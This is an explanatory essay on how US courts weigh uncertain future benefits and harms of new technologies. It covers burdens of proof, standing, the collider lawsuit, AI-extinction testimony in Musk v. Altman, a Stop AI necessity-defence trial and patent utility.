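# How courts weigh uncertain future benefits of new technologies against present harms

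## What courts compare when a technology is new

Courts often have to rule on a technology before anyone knows what it will do. Film studios may sue the maker of a device that copies television programmes, an inventor may claim a patent on a chemical with no settled use, or a state may restrict an AI product and face a legal challenge from its developer. In each dispute, at least one side predicts that the technology will cure or enrich people, or that it will injure them. Judges call such a prediction *speculative* when the evidence before them does not adequately support it, and they usually give speculative predictions little or no weight.

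A court decides between parties on the evidence they bring. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the law professor Gregory Dickinson considers this a strength, because courts work on known facts and each side has an interest in persuading them. It also means that people outside the lawsuit have little say, and that the legal question determines which benefits and harms count. The law professor Rebecca Crootof gives an example in *Technology Law* (2025), a coursebook she wrote with BJ Ard. A car company could order a self-driving car to drive itself away after its owner misses a payment. The usual legal analysis focuses on whether the departing car might hurt someone, because the purpose of repossession law is public safety. Crootof saw other interests at stake, including due process and the chance to deal with a human being, and concluded that ordinary judicial decisions are poorly suited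 to considering them all.

The comparison can also leave out real injuries. Dickinson points out that where injury law depends on fault, the victim of a car accident recovers damages only if someone's wrongful conduct caused the accident.

### Who has to prove what

The *burden of proof* is the duty to convince the court of a point. Whoever bears it loses if the evidence is too weak, even when the other side has proved nothing. The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be, and the U.S. Supreme Court described three levels in *Addington v. Texas* (1979). In an ordinary suit over money, the plaintiff needs a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning the claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal trial, the state must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. "Clear and convincing" evidence lies in between, and courts require it in some fraud cases and before the government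 deports someone. Preponderance divides the risk of a mistaken decision roughly equally between the parties, while the criminal standard puts almost all of that risk on society.

*Addington* itself turned on a forecast. Texas wanted to confine Frank Addington to a mental hospital indefinitely. He conceded that he was ill but disputed that he was probably dangerous. The justices rejected the ordinary civil standard, because a person whom the state wrongly confines stands to lose much more than the state does. They did not insist on the criminal standard either, since they doubted that a state could ever prove future dangerousness beyond a reasonable doubt. They settled on the middle level. The stakes pushed the threshold up and the limits of prediction held it down. (They also admitted that nobody had studied how much these formulas change what jurors do.)

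However, judges may not raise the standard of proof whenever a lot is at stake. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a U.S. Supreme Court case about overtime pay, sales representatives argued that their employer should have to prove its exemption from the overtime rules by clear and convincing evidence, because the public has an interest in fair wages. The Court unanimously disagreed, declining to "choose sides in a policy debate". Preponderance of the evidence is the default standard in American civil cases. A higher standard applies only if a statute sets one, if the Constitution demands one, or in rare cases where the government takes unusually coercive action against an individual, such as stripping someone of citizenship. By the same reasoning, a judge in a civil suit has no general authority to change the standard because a technology might save or kill millions of people.

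### An invented example

Suppose a company has developed a new treatment for drinking water. It will certainly kill 100 people through a rare reaction that doctors cannot screen for. It has a 10% chance of wiping out an infection that would otherwise kill 10,000 people, and a 90% chance of doing no good. On average, the treatment would save 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000 lives and kill 100 people, so a planner who simply counted lives would approve it. The planner would approve it at any chance of success above 100 ÷ 10,000, or 1%.

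If the law requires the company to prove that the treatment will save more lives than it takes, the company must show that this is more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50%. Nobody disputes the 100 deaths, but the treatment has only a 10% chance of saving 10,000 people. The company has therefore failed to prove the benefit, so the judge counts it as zero and rules against the treatment.

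The planner and the judge differ because the planner uses a threshold of 1% and the judge uses 50%. A 50% threshold makes sense if a mistake in either direction does about the same harm, which is roughly what the Supreme Court assumes for a private dispute over money. But here, approving a useless treatment leads to 100 deaths, while refusing one that would have worked leads to 9,900.

Moving the burden of proof can reverse the result. If the treatment can go ahead unless an objector proves that it is a bad gamble, the objector must show that the chance of success is below 1%. The evidence puts it at 10%, so the company wins on the same facts. What the objector must prove matters as much as who bears the burden. If it is enough to prove that the treatment will fail, the objector wins easily, because failure is 90% likely. Litigants also seldom agree on a figure. When their experts contradict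 each other or offer no number, whoever bears the burden loses for that reason alone.

The company's lawyer might instead argue that the 10% chance is itself a fact, which the company has proved. That could work if the legal rule gives credit for a chance of a benefit, and not only for the benefit itself.

Suppose instead that the legislature has already voted to put the treatment in the water, on a forecast that it is worth the risk, and the objector asks a court to strike the law down. The main question is now the *standard of review*, which is how closely a court checks a decision by a legislature, agency or lower court. Lawyers call the legislature's forecast a *predictive judgment*. A judge who defers to it asks only whether reasonable legislators could have made it, not whether it is right. Here they could have, so the treatment goes ahead, although the company could never have proved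 its benefit at trial. The same deference would protect a law banning the treatment because of the 100 deaths. Judges defer in a similar way to some regulators' forecasts.

Legislatures can also set the burden by statute. Congress, for example, requires a company to produce evidence that a new drug is safe before selling it. Crootof and Ard, in *Structuring Techlaw* (2021), use this requirement as their example of precaution, and they acknowledge that patients may die while a company runs further tests on a cancer drug that would have helped them.

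### Which side is uncertain

In some disputes, the harm has already happened but the benefit is only predicted. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, when the safer roads that such cars promised were still a forecast. If a technology's defenders bear the burden of proof in a case like this, the court may never weigh the predicted benefit, which is their best argument.

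In other cases, the benefit is present and the harm uncertain. Leaded petrol is the standard cautionary example. People recognised its risks to public health as early as the 1920s, but according to Crootof and Ard, industry lobbyists held off regulation for more than 50 years, partly by obscuring the data on how much harm it did. The industry profited from this uncertainty as long as its opponents had to prove the harm.

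Sometimes the benefits and the harms are both uncertain. In the late 1960s and 1970s, international lawyers expected that states would soon be able to modify the weather, and some proposed new legal regimes to govern it, but the technology never arrived. Disputes over *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are often uncertain on both sides too. Developers point to future medicines and discoveries, while critics fear *catastrophic risk*, meaning mass death, loss of human control over AI, or damage on a national or global scale. Neither side can prove its forecast the way a plaintiff can prove a broken leg, so the choice of who bears the burden of proof nearly decides the case. Other disputes about AI involve harm that has already happened. A person whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime has a present injury, and Dickinson argues that ordinary defamation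 law can already deal with such cases.

A court can also avoid weighing the future. It can refuse to hear the claim, for instance because the person suing lacks *standing* (has not suffered, and does not imminently face, a concrete injury), or it can leave the choice to the legislature. Or it can make the technology's owner pay money instead of issuing an *injunction*, a court order to do or stop doing something. In the water example, a judge might turn the objectors away because nobody can say which 100 people will die, or might allow the treatment and make the company compensate the families of those who die. Neither course is neutral, because the treatment goes into the water either way.

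### Permission or precaution

Scholars disagree about how to decide where the burden falls. Dickinson wants the default to favour the technology, and he begins with history. The Catholic Church hailed the printing press as a "divine art", then came to fear it, demanded prior approval of new books and drew up an index of forbidden ones. In 1899 a writer in a Brooklyn newspaper warned that magazines were spreading "brain-rot". In 1954, after Senate hearings on comic books and juvenile delinquency, publishers adopted a code of self-censorship to avoid regulation.

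Dickinson adds the economist Friedrich Hayek's "knowledge problem" to this pattern of wonder, fear and legislation. To write a good rule for self-driving cars, legislators would need to know how much risk each person will accept for how much convenience. That knowledge is scattered among millions of people, some of whom don't have it until they are forced to choose. He therefore expects early rules to misfire and to favour big companies that can afford to comply. When Mississippi required social media platforms to verify their users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating there. Dickinson would let innovation proceed and rely on the general law of fraud, negligence and defective products once somebody gets hurt. Under this approach, which he calls "a jurisprudential allocation of burdens", the innovator needs no permission and the injured person has to prove the injury.

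The history is the weaker half of the argument because its examples, books, magazines and comics, mainly threatened morals and authority. With asbestos, chlorofluorocarbons and leaded petrol, lawmakers acted too late. Relying on lawsuits after the event also requires a harm that somebody can trace and a court can repair. Dickinson concedes that tracing is hard when a neural network makes the mistake, though he thinks existing doctrines can cope. He has less to offer where the harm is too large or too permanent for damages to put right. The knowledge problem is harder to answer, but if legislators cannot foresee a technology's benefits, they also cannot foresee the harm that waiting could cause.

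Crootof and Ard's "techlaw uncertainties" method has three steps. First, a lawmaker identifies what is legally unclear: whether existing law applies, whether it should, and which institution ought to decide. Second, the lawmaker explicitly chooses between a permissive and a precautionary approach; Crootof and Ard do not favour one default for everything. Third, the lawmaker chooses between stretching old law, writing new law and rethinking the whole regime. The finished coursebook, which the University of Richmond announced in *Technology and the law* (2026), applies the method to railways, smartphones and imaginary teleporters.

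Lawmakers usually take the middle step, choosing between a permissive and a precautionary approach, without noticing. The permissive approach adds no new regulation until someone identifies a sufficiently likely and serious harm, so the people at risk carry the burden of showing harm. The precautionary approach restricts the technology until its proponents justify it. It is related to the *precautionary principle*, the rule that regulators may act against a serious risk before science has established it. Crootof and Ard argue that cost-benefit analysis is not a neutral way to avoid this choice, because the analysis takes time and lawmakers must either allow or restrict the technology in the meantime.

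Both camps draw on public choice theory, the economic study of how interest groups shape law, but reach opposite conclusions. Dickinson expects concentrated industries to capture the regulators. Crootof and Ard expect those industries to block regulation, while members of the public, each with little at stake, fail to organise. They argue that overly lax rules last longer than overcautious ones, because industry will work to change a rule that is too strict, but often no one is motivated to change one that is too lax. Both can be right, because a large company may welcome rules that burden its smaller rivals and fight rules that would take its own product off the market.

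They advise precaution for significant or irreversible threats and permission for "generative or unthreatening" technologies. This leaves out the hardest case, a technology that is both generative and threatening, which is how many people would describe frontier AI. The advice also helps legislators more than judges, who mostly have to apply the burden of proof the law already sets. The two approaches are also compatible. In *The Regulation of Inchoate Technologies*, Gervais (2010) urged regulators to hold back from technologies that are still evolving unpredictably, yet considered the precautionary principle the best framework for regulating them, and possibly the only coherent one.

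### Which cases reach a judgment

Decided cases are a skewed sample of how law applies to new technology, because most innovations cause no legal trouble. *Technology Law* gives the example of speed limits, which apply to this year's Honda Civic as they did to last year's without any litigation, and warns that a focus on radically new technologies captures only the times when the law falls short. When disputes do arise, the parties tend to settle those with a predictable outcome, so judges mostly decide close cases between litigants who can afford years in court.

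Comparing a court's prediction with what happened later introduces further distortions. If a court allows a technology, people can eventually count at least some of its benefits and harms, but if the court stops it, they can only guess at both. If a judge refuses the water treatment and it would have worked, 10,000 people die of the infection and nobody learns that the treatment would have saved them. Visible outcomes can also mislead. If the judge approves the treatment, there is a nine in ten chance that it fails, 100 people die and the approval looks like a blunder, even though its expected benefit outweighed its expected harm. A list of famous rulings that turned out badly is therefore more likely to include mistaken approvals than mistaken refusals, and it cannot show how often judges err.

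## When a predicted harm is certain enough for a court to hear

A prediction of disaster must pass several legal tests before a judge or jury may weigh it. Federal courts turn away people whose predicted injury is too remote. Trial judges can keep a jury from hearing expert testimony about a danger. If a defendant broke the law to avert a catastrophe, the court may decide that the catastrophe does not count as an emergency. Courts developed these tests in disputes where the feared injury was usually limited and fairly imminent, and the tests are poorly suited to predictions of mass death.

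### Who may sue over a risk

Standing derives from Article III of the US Constitution, which limits federal courts to deciding "cases" and "controversies". A plaintiff must show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, that the defendant's conduct causes it, and that a ruling could remedy it. An association may sue for its members if at least one of them could have sued alone. State courts set their own standing rules, and many are more lenient.

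The U.S. Supreme Court read "imminent" strictly in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). A 2008 statute had widened the government's power to intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups argued that it would pick up their conversations too, because they regularly spoke to people the government was likely to watch. An appeals court let them sue because it found this reasonably likely. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four, holding that a future injury must be "certainly impending". Justice Samuel Alito wrote that, before any plaintiff was harmed, the government would have to target the plaintiffs' contacts, choose this statute over its other powers, get approval from the surveillance court, succeed in the interception, and catch a conversation in which a plaintiff took part. Alito gave no probabilities, but if each step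 had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

Dissenting in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that the government was about as likely to intercept the plaintiffs' communications as most future events that common sense tells people to expect. He listed earlier cases in which the Court had accepted less than certainty, and the majority conceded in a footnote that a "substantial risk" had sometimes been enough. A year later, in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Court said that plaintiffs could show either a certainly impending injury or a substantial risk of one, but it has never attached a percentage to either phrase.

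In June 2013, a little over three months after the ruling, the intelligence contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents that revealed large-scale collection under the same statute. The leak made several links in Alito's chain look much less speculative, though it did not prove that the government had recorded any particular plaintiff. The majority had also reasoned that people could still challenge the statute, because the government must notify them when it uses such surveillance against them in court. But the Justice Department had not been notifying defendants when its evidence derived indirectly from this surveillance, and it started to do so only later that year.

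Seven years before *Clapper*, the federal appeals court in Washington found that a far smaller risk counted as an injury. *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (D.C. Circuit, 2006) concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer and so lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had exempted some uses from an international phase-out, and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that the exemptions were too generous. Three judges dismissed the case for lack of standing in March 2006. NRDC asked them to reconsider, and in August they withdrew their opinion and found that NRDC had standing.

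The estimates before the court put each person's lifetime risk of developing a non-fatal skin cancer because of the exemptions at between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 129,000, too low for any individual to call the harm imminent. But NRDC had nearly half a million members, so the expected number of cancers among them was about 2.5 on the lower estimate and 3.9 on the higher. The judges inferred that two to four members would get cancer, and they accepted that as an injury. If the cases are independent, the chance that at least one member gets such a cancer is about 92% on the lower estimate and 98% on the higher. The judges expressed no opinion on whether courts should count this way in general, and NRDC then lost on the merits because the international decisions it relied on were not law that an American court could enforce.

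Later rulings narrowed this route. In *Public Citizen v. NHTSA* (2007), a dispute about tyre-pressure warnings in cars, the same appeals court required challengers to show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial total probability of harm. Otherwise almost anyone could challenge almost any regulation, since nearly every rule shifts some risk slightly. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), about logging in national forests, the Supreme Court refused to presume that a large organisation must have some affected member. It required the organisation to name one, unless the activity affects all its members.

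An activity that might kill everyone affects all of an association's members, so *Summers* is less of an obstacle to a suit over human extinction than the arithmetic of the ozone case. Suppose an event that would kill the whole population at once had a 1 in 129,000 chance of happening. The expected number of deaths among 500,000 members would still be 3.9. But the members would all die together or not at all, so the chance that any of them is harmed would be only 1 in 129,000, no matter how many members the association recruited. An association can combine many small, separate risks into a near-certain injury, but when its members share a single risk, it has to convince the judge that the event itself is reasonably likely, however many people would die.

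A government may find it easier to sue over a predicted harm. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), five justices let a state sue over the EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, writing that the risk of catastrophic harm, "though remote, is nevertheless real". However, Massachusetts was already losing coastline to the sea, and the majority gave states special consideration that private groups do not get.

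Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in November 2026, citing the danger of cyberattacks as well as catastrophic risk (Nagle, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*, 2026). Their suit may soon test how far these rulings extend. Cyberattacks are the easier ground for standing because they have identifiable victims and have already happened. Lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* were doubtful about suing to prevent extinction itself.

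### The collider and the end of the world

In March 2008 Walter Wagner, a former radiation safety officer living in Hawaii, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish writer, sued the US Department of Energy and others in federal court over the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that the European physics laboratory CERN was completing near Geneva. They feared that its collisions could create microscopic black holes. If one survived, it might sink into the Earth and grow until it had swallowed the planet. They also feared "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. They asked for an injunction until somebody had properly reviewed the danger.

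The courts decided *Sancho v. Department of Energy* without ruling on the physics. The plaintiffs relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires an environmental study before any "major Federal action". The United States had contributed about $531 million to the Large Hadron Collider, less than a tenth of the cost, and had no control over how CERN ran it. In September 2008 Judge Helen Gillmor held that this was not a major federal action and dismissed the case. In August 2010, five months after high-energy collisions began, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the plaintiffs lacked standing. It called their worry a "speculative fear of future harm" and added that a ruling in their favour would not have protected them, because the US government could not stop CERN.

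Both courts would have reached the same result even if the danger had been real, which the legal scholar Eric Johnson found disturbing. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article in the *Tennessee Law Review*, he argued that courts need a way to judge such claims on their substance, though he took no side on whether the collider was dangerous. He worried that judges cannot redo the physics, and that most people who can either work on the project or hope to use its results. Cost-benefit analysis also gives little guidance, since almost any probability multiplied by the loss of the Earth outweighs whatever an experiment might discover.

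Johnson proposed that judges examine the people and institutions vouching for safety. A judge can ask whether the underlying theory is settled, whether the calculations have a record of errors, and whether loyalty, careers or money might lead experts to overlook a problem. He used the collider as an example, because the case for its safety had changed over time. Physicists first thought that such machines could not make black holes. When newer theories suggested that they might, physicists relied on the prediction that tiny black holes evaporate at once, which nobody has observed. By 2008 they had added arguments from astronomy. Cosmic rays strike the Earth with more energy than the collider's beams and have not destroyed it. But any black holes they make might fly straight through the planet, while some from the collider could move slowly enough to stay. So the physicists Steven Giddings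 and Michelangelo Mangano looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop a fast-moving black hole and have survived for very long periods.

The philosopher Toby Ord and two colleagues, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, put a related worry into mathematical form in *Probing the Improbable* (2008). Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

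P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a safety study finds a one-in-a-billion risk, one study in a thousand contains a serious flaw, and the risk is one in a thousand if this study is flawed. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the risk. That is a thousand times the figure in the study, so nearly all of the total risk comes from the possibility that the experts made a mistake.

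This argument is difficult to use in court because someone has to estimate the risk that remains if the experts are wrong. The one-in-a-thousand figure above is invented, and a plaintiff could just as easily invent one in ten. Under the ordinary burden of proof, a judge would treat either number as unproved. A judge who waived the burden because the stakes were so high would have to grant an injunction to anyone who described a terrible enough harm, including harm from *not* building something. Examining experts' motives has a similar flaw, since specialists in almost every field have a career interest in that field. An injunction would also have stopped the collider, which in 2012 produced the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists had sought for decades.

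The planet's survival supports the physicists, who had good arguments before the collider started. It is weaker evidence on whether judges should ignore claims of this kind, because a court that wrongly dismissed one would not survive to learn of its mistake. Johnson's approach would be most useful where experts disagree or speak against their own interests, and AI fits that description better than the collider did. In Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, the campaigner Connor Leahy recalled that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a 2023 statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A sceptical judge could still ask whether such warnings also advertise how powerful the product is.

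### What an expert may tell the jury

Plaintiffs who have standing still need evidence, and for a prediction about technology that usually means an expert witness. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party calling an expert must show that the witness is qualified and, more likely than not, that the testimony

- will help the jury to understand the evidence or decide a fact,
- rests on sufficient facts or data,
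- comes from reliable principles and methods, and
- applies those methods reliably to the case.

Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), federal judges have checked whether an expert's method is reliable enough to admit the testimony and left the conclusion to the jury. *Daubert* suggested considering whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, how often it errs, and whether the field accepts it. A forecast of an event that has never happened does poorly on testing and error rate.

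Rule 403 lets a judge exclude any kind of relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof. Unfair prejudice means a push towards deciding on an improper basis, such as fear. A planner gives a predicted harm more weight the more severe it is, but under Rule 403 that severity can be a reason to keep evidence of the harm from the jury.

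Both rules came up in *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued Altman and the company for turning a charity into a business. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was Musk's expert on AI safety. OpenAI asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to exclude his testimony, and her ruling is in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). Russell offered four opinions:

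1. AI is a powerful and transformative technology.
2. Without more investment and progress in understanding and controlling it, AI presents substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects and malfunction.
3. Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks, despite the risks.
4. If nobody adequately addresses the risks, they could become catastrophic.

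The judge admitted the first three opinions. Russell had studied AI for nearly fifty years, so he was qualified. OpenAI objected that he had not examined its safety practices, but she thought the testimony could still help jurors decide whether the company had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. She also saw no unfair prejudice in it, since Musk had started a for-profit AI company himself. OpenAI objected that the third opinion rested on Russell's word and an anonymous news article. She answered that long experience can be a sufficient basis, and noted that he had also cited the enormous private investment in AI.

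Gonzalez Rogers excluded Russell's fourth opinion, which cited other people's estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. OpenAI complained that he had not analysed the estimates himself. At the pretrial hearing in March 2026, according to Local News Matters, OpenAI's lawyer attributed to Russell a risk of 1% to 3% a year for ten years, which compounds to about 10% to 26% over the decade. Musk's lawyers replied that they cited industry leaders' estimates only to support Russell's view that a risk existed, and confirmed that he did not adopt the probabilities as his own. That made the estimates hearsay, meaning statements made outside the courtroom and offered as proof that they are true. Experts may use hearsay in forming an opinion, but they may not simply pass it on to the jury. Gonzalez Rogers added that, under Rule 403, the danger of unfair prejudice substantially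 outweighed the value of the fourth opinion to the extent that it relied on these unsupported probabilities.

The second and fourth opinions concern the same risks and differ mainly in how bad the outcome could be. The judge did not find that catastrophe was unlikely, nor did she object to rough estimates as such. In the same order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, she considered an estimate by Musk's damages expert, Paul Wazzan, who attributed 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions. OpenAI called that unreliable too, but she found that he had adequately explained it. Wazzan had worked out the figure himself and could defend it under cross-examination, while nobody in the courtroom could do that for the extinction estimates.

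An expert who testified to their own numerical estimate would remove the hearsay problem but face another under Rule 702. Surveys of specialists, trends in what AI systems can do and records of near misses are all some evidence, but none of them provides an error rate for predictions of extinction. Russell's weaker claim, that catastrophe is possible, needs no number, but a bare possibility gives a jury very little help in deciding most cases, which makes it easier to exclude under Rule 403.

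Musk's side tried again on April 30, 2026, before the jury came in. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) gives the fullest account of the exchange. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, insisted that the extinction scenarios were "real risks". "I believe you may believe that," the judge replied. Molo answered that many experts around the world agreed, and that "we all could die because of AI". The judge found it ironic that Musk was building a company in the same field despite the risks, and said that plenty of people would not want to put humanity's future in his hands. She then gave a broader reason than the one in her order, saying, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." A federal court might hold such a trial one day, she said, but this case concerned a charitable trust.

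The jury still heard about AI's dangers. Musk testified that AI "could also kill everyone". Russell, keeping to the permitted subjects, described discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbot users who develop psychosis, and warned about a "winner take all" race, as SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial* reported. This testimony did not decide the case, because on May 18, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for suing. Gonzalez Rogers adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Gonzalez Rogers's exclusion of the fourth opinion is one trial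 judge's ruling in a case about something else, and it does not bind other courts.

### Breaking the law to prevent a catastrophe

Russell also testified that year in a San Francisco criminal trial in which the defence was meant to rest on the risk of extinction. On February 22, 2025, members of the protest group Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. The protesters refused a police offer to let them continue on the public pavement a few feet away, and officers cut the chain and cited them. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, became the first of the group to stand trial in the city. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity, which excuses a crime committed to prevent something worse, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). The defence had also subpoenaed Altman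 to give evidence about the danger, but a judge quashed the subpoena.

Under California's standard jury instruction, a defendant who pleads necessity must prove that

1. she acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else,
2. she had no adequate legal alternative,
3. her acts did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided,
4. she actually believed that they were necessary to prevent the harm,
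5. a reasonable person would have believed so too, and
6. she did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

The defendant's standard of proof is preponderance of the evidence, far lighter than the prosecution's burden. But the judge will give the jury the instruction only if the defendant first shows that there is enough evidence on every element for a jury to consider.

A defendant claiming necessity does not have to prove that the disaster would probably have happened. Someone who sees smoke and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a child is inside may reasonably break down the door. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group’s Criminal Trial* reported that Stop AI's members often quote AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a one-in-five chance that the kinds of AI now in development could wipe humanity out. A risk of that size could be enough for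 necessity.

The defence has more difficulty showing that the harm was imminent and that there was no legal alternative. Kaufmyn told reporters that there was a credible risk of extinction within one to three years, which leaves time to write to a legislator, as a burning house does not. On April 30, 2026, California's Court of Appeal ruled in *People v. Hsiung* against animal rights activists who had entered farms without permission and argued that they were rescuing animals. The court rejected the defence partly because the activists had prepared well in advance and had taken legal advice, according to Duane Morris' *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case* (2026). By that reasoning, people who believe that a catastrophe is coming weaken their claim to be acting in an emergency when they plan a careful, nonviolent response, as Stop AI did when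 it brought a chain and a lock after months of similar protests.

Federal law is stricter still. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a case about protesters who had disrupted an Arizona tax office over American policy in El Salvador, the Ninth Circuit held that necessity is never a defense for *indirect* civil disobedience, meaning the breach of a law that is not itself the target of the protest. The court reasoned that the protesters had a lawful alternative, however unlikely it was to succeed, because Congress might always change its mind. *Schoon* does not bind California's courts, but its reasoning fits Stop AI, which was not protesting the law of trespass. Stop AI's best answer is that political change may come too late if extinction is only a year or two away. It would then have to explain how locking a door helped, since the blockade took place on a Saturday, when OpenAI's offices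 were closed, and the police removed the chain the same day.

In June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Public accounts do not make clear whether the jury could consider necessity. Neither the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* nor Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* mentions an instruction on it. Russell's appearance suggests that Judge Michael Begert allowed some evidence about the dangers of AI, but a judge can admit such testimony without instructing the jury on the defence. If he gave the instruction, the jury rejected the argument that the threat of extinction justified the blockade. If he did not, the jury never ruled on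 that argument and convicted her only on the facts of the blockade, which the defendants had openly admitted.

Kaufmyn received 14 days in jail, of which she was due to serve seven, and fines and fees that she could pay off with 128 hours of community service. The judge also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. He dismissed the charge of interfering with a business, a decision Mishaan attributed to First Amendment concerns. Democracy Now! interviewed her from jail and said she was believed to be the first person imprisoned for protesting against the development of AI. By then Stop AI had begun demonstrating outside City Hall and planned to lobby the city's supervisors. "They're the ones that need to stop those companies," Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF. A prosecutor could quote that remark in the next trial as evidence that the protesters have a legal alternative.

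## Patent law: proving that an invention is useful now

People who predict a catastrophe have trouble getting a court to hear them, and inventors who predict a benefit can have similar trouble getting a patent. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually until 20 years after the application. Since 1790 American law has offered patents only for "useful" inventions, a requirement lawyers call *patent utility*. Few machines fail it, but it causes trouble in chemistry and biology, where researchers often make a substance before they know what it is good for. A rival may file first if they wait until they find a use, but if they file at once they can offer only a prediction that the substance will be useful.

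### A steroid with no known use

The leading US case is the Supreme Court's *Brenner v. Manson* (1966). In January 1960 a chemist named Manson applied for a patent on a process for making certain steroids. Howard Ringold and George Rosenkranz had obtained a patent on the same process a few months earlier, but Manson said he had invented it first and asked the Patent Office to decide between them. An examiner rejected his application without deciding who was first, because Manson had not disclosed any use for the steroid the process produced.

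Manson argued that his process was useful because a close chemical relative of his steroid had inhibited tumours in mice, scientists were seriously investigating the whole class of compounds, and the process successfully produced the steroid. The specialist court that then heard patent appeals thought it enough that the process worked, so long as nobody alleged that the product was harmful.

The Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two. Justice Abe Fortas rejected the mouse evidence because Manson himself had acknowledged that steroids were unpredictable, so a result with one compound did not show enough about a similar one. He answered the other two arguments by treating a patent as a bargain in which the public gives up its freedom to use an invention in return for a benefit. The inventor has not provided that benefit until "specific benefit exists in currently available form". Fortas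 also warned that a patent on a process with no known use might cover a huge, undefined field and discourage other people from exploring it. He accepted that something useless today might prove valuable tomorrow, but wrote that "a patent is not a hunting license" and that it compensates inventors only for a successful search.

Justice John Marshall Harlan, in dissent, feared that the rule would slow research. One chemist's discovery often lets another take the last, easier step to a product, he wrote, so the law should encourage the first chemist to publish. Without the prospect of a patent, the first chemist would logically keep the process secret until someone found a use. Harlan also thought that Fortas's worry about broad monopolies would apply to any patented product, since people may find a hundred new uses for it. Before 1950, as far as he could tell, the Patent Office had commonly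 granted chemical patents without a stated use, and chemistry had flourished. If Congress wanted a stricter rule, it could gather the evidence that the justices lacked.

Both opinions rested on forecasts about how chemists would behave, and neither justice had data. Fortas won partly because he put the burden on the inventor and would not allow such a monopoly unless the statute clearly commanded it. Harlan would have resolved the same doubt in favour of basic research.

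Dromostanolone, one of the family of steroids that Ringold and Rosenkranz's patent covered, went on sale in the United States in 1961 as a treatment for breast cancer, five years before the ruling. That did not help Manson, who had to show a use when he applied. His defeat did not leave the process free for everyone, because Ringold and Rosenkranz kept their patent. Harlan's forecast is hard to check, because nobody can count the discoveries that chemists did not make. According to Sibley, in *Practical Utility*, critics called the requirement vague and burdensome and said that it discouraged pharmaceutical research.

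### How much testing is enough

Drug companies usually apply for patents years before they test a compound on people, so a strict reading of *Brenner* would have denied many of them patents. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country, took up the problem in *In re Brana* (1995). Miguel Braña and four colleagues had applied for a patent on compounds that they described as better anti-tumour agents than earlier ones. They had tested their compounds on human tumour cells in the laboratory. One of the earlier compounds had worked very well against two standard leukaemias that researchers implant in mice.

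The Patent Office objected that the application named no specific disease and that mouse tests were a poor guide to success in people. The judges disagreed on both points. The implanted cells originally came from mice with leukaemia, so the comparison identified a real disease. An examiner must also accept an inventor's stated use unless a specialist would have reason to doubt it, and the Patent Office had found no such reason. Even if it had, Braña and the other applicants had supplied results that would have answered the doubt, showing that several of the new compounds worked against one of the mouse leukaemias.

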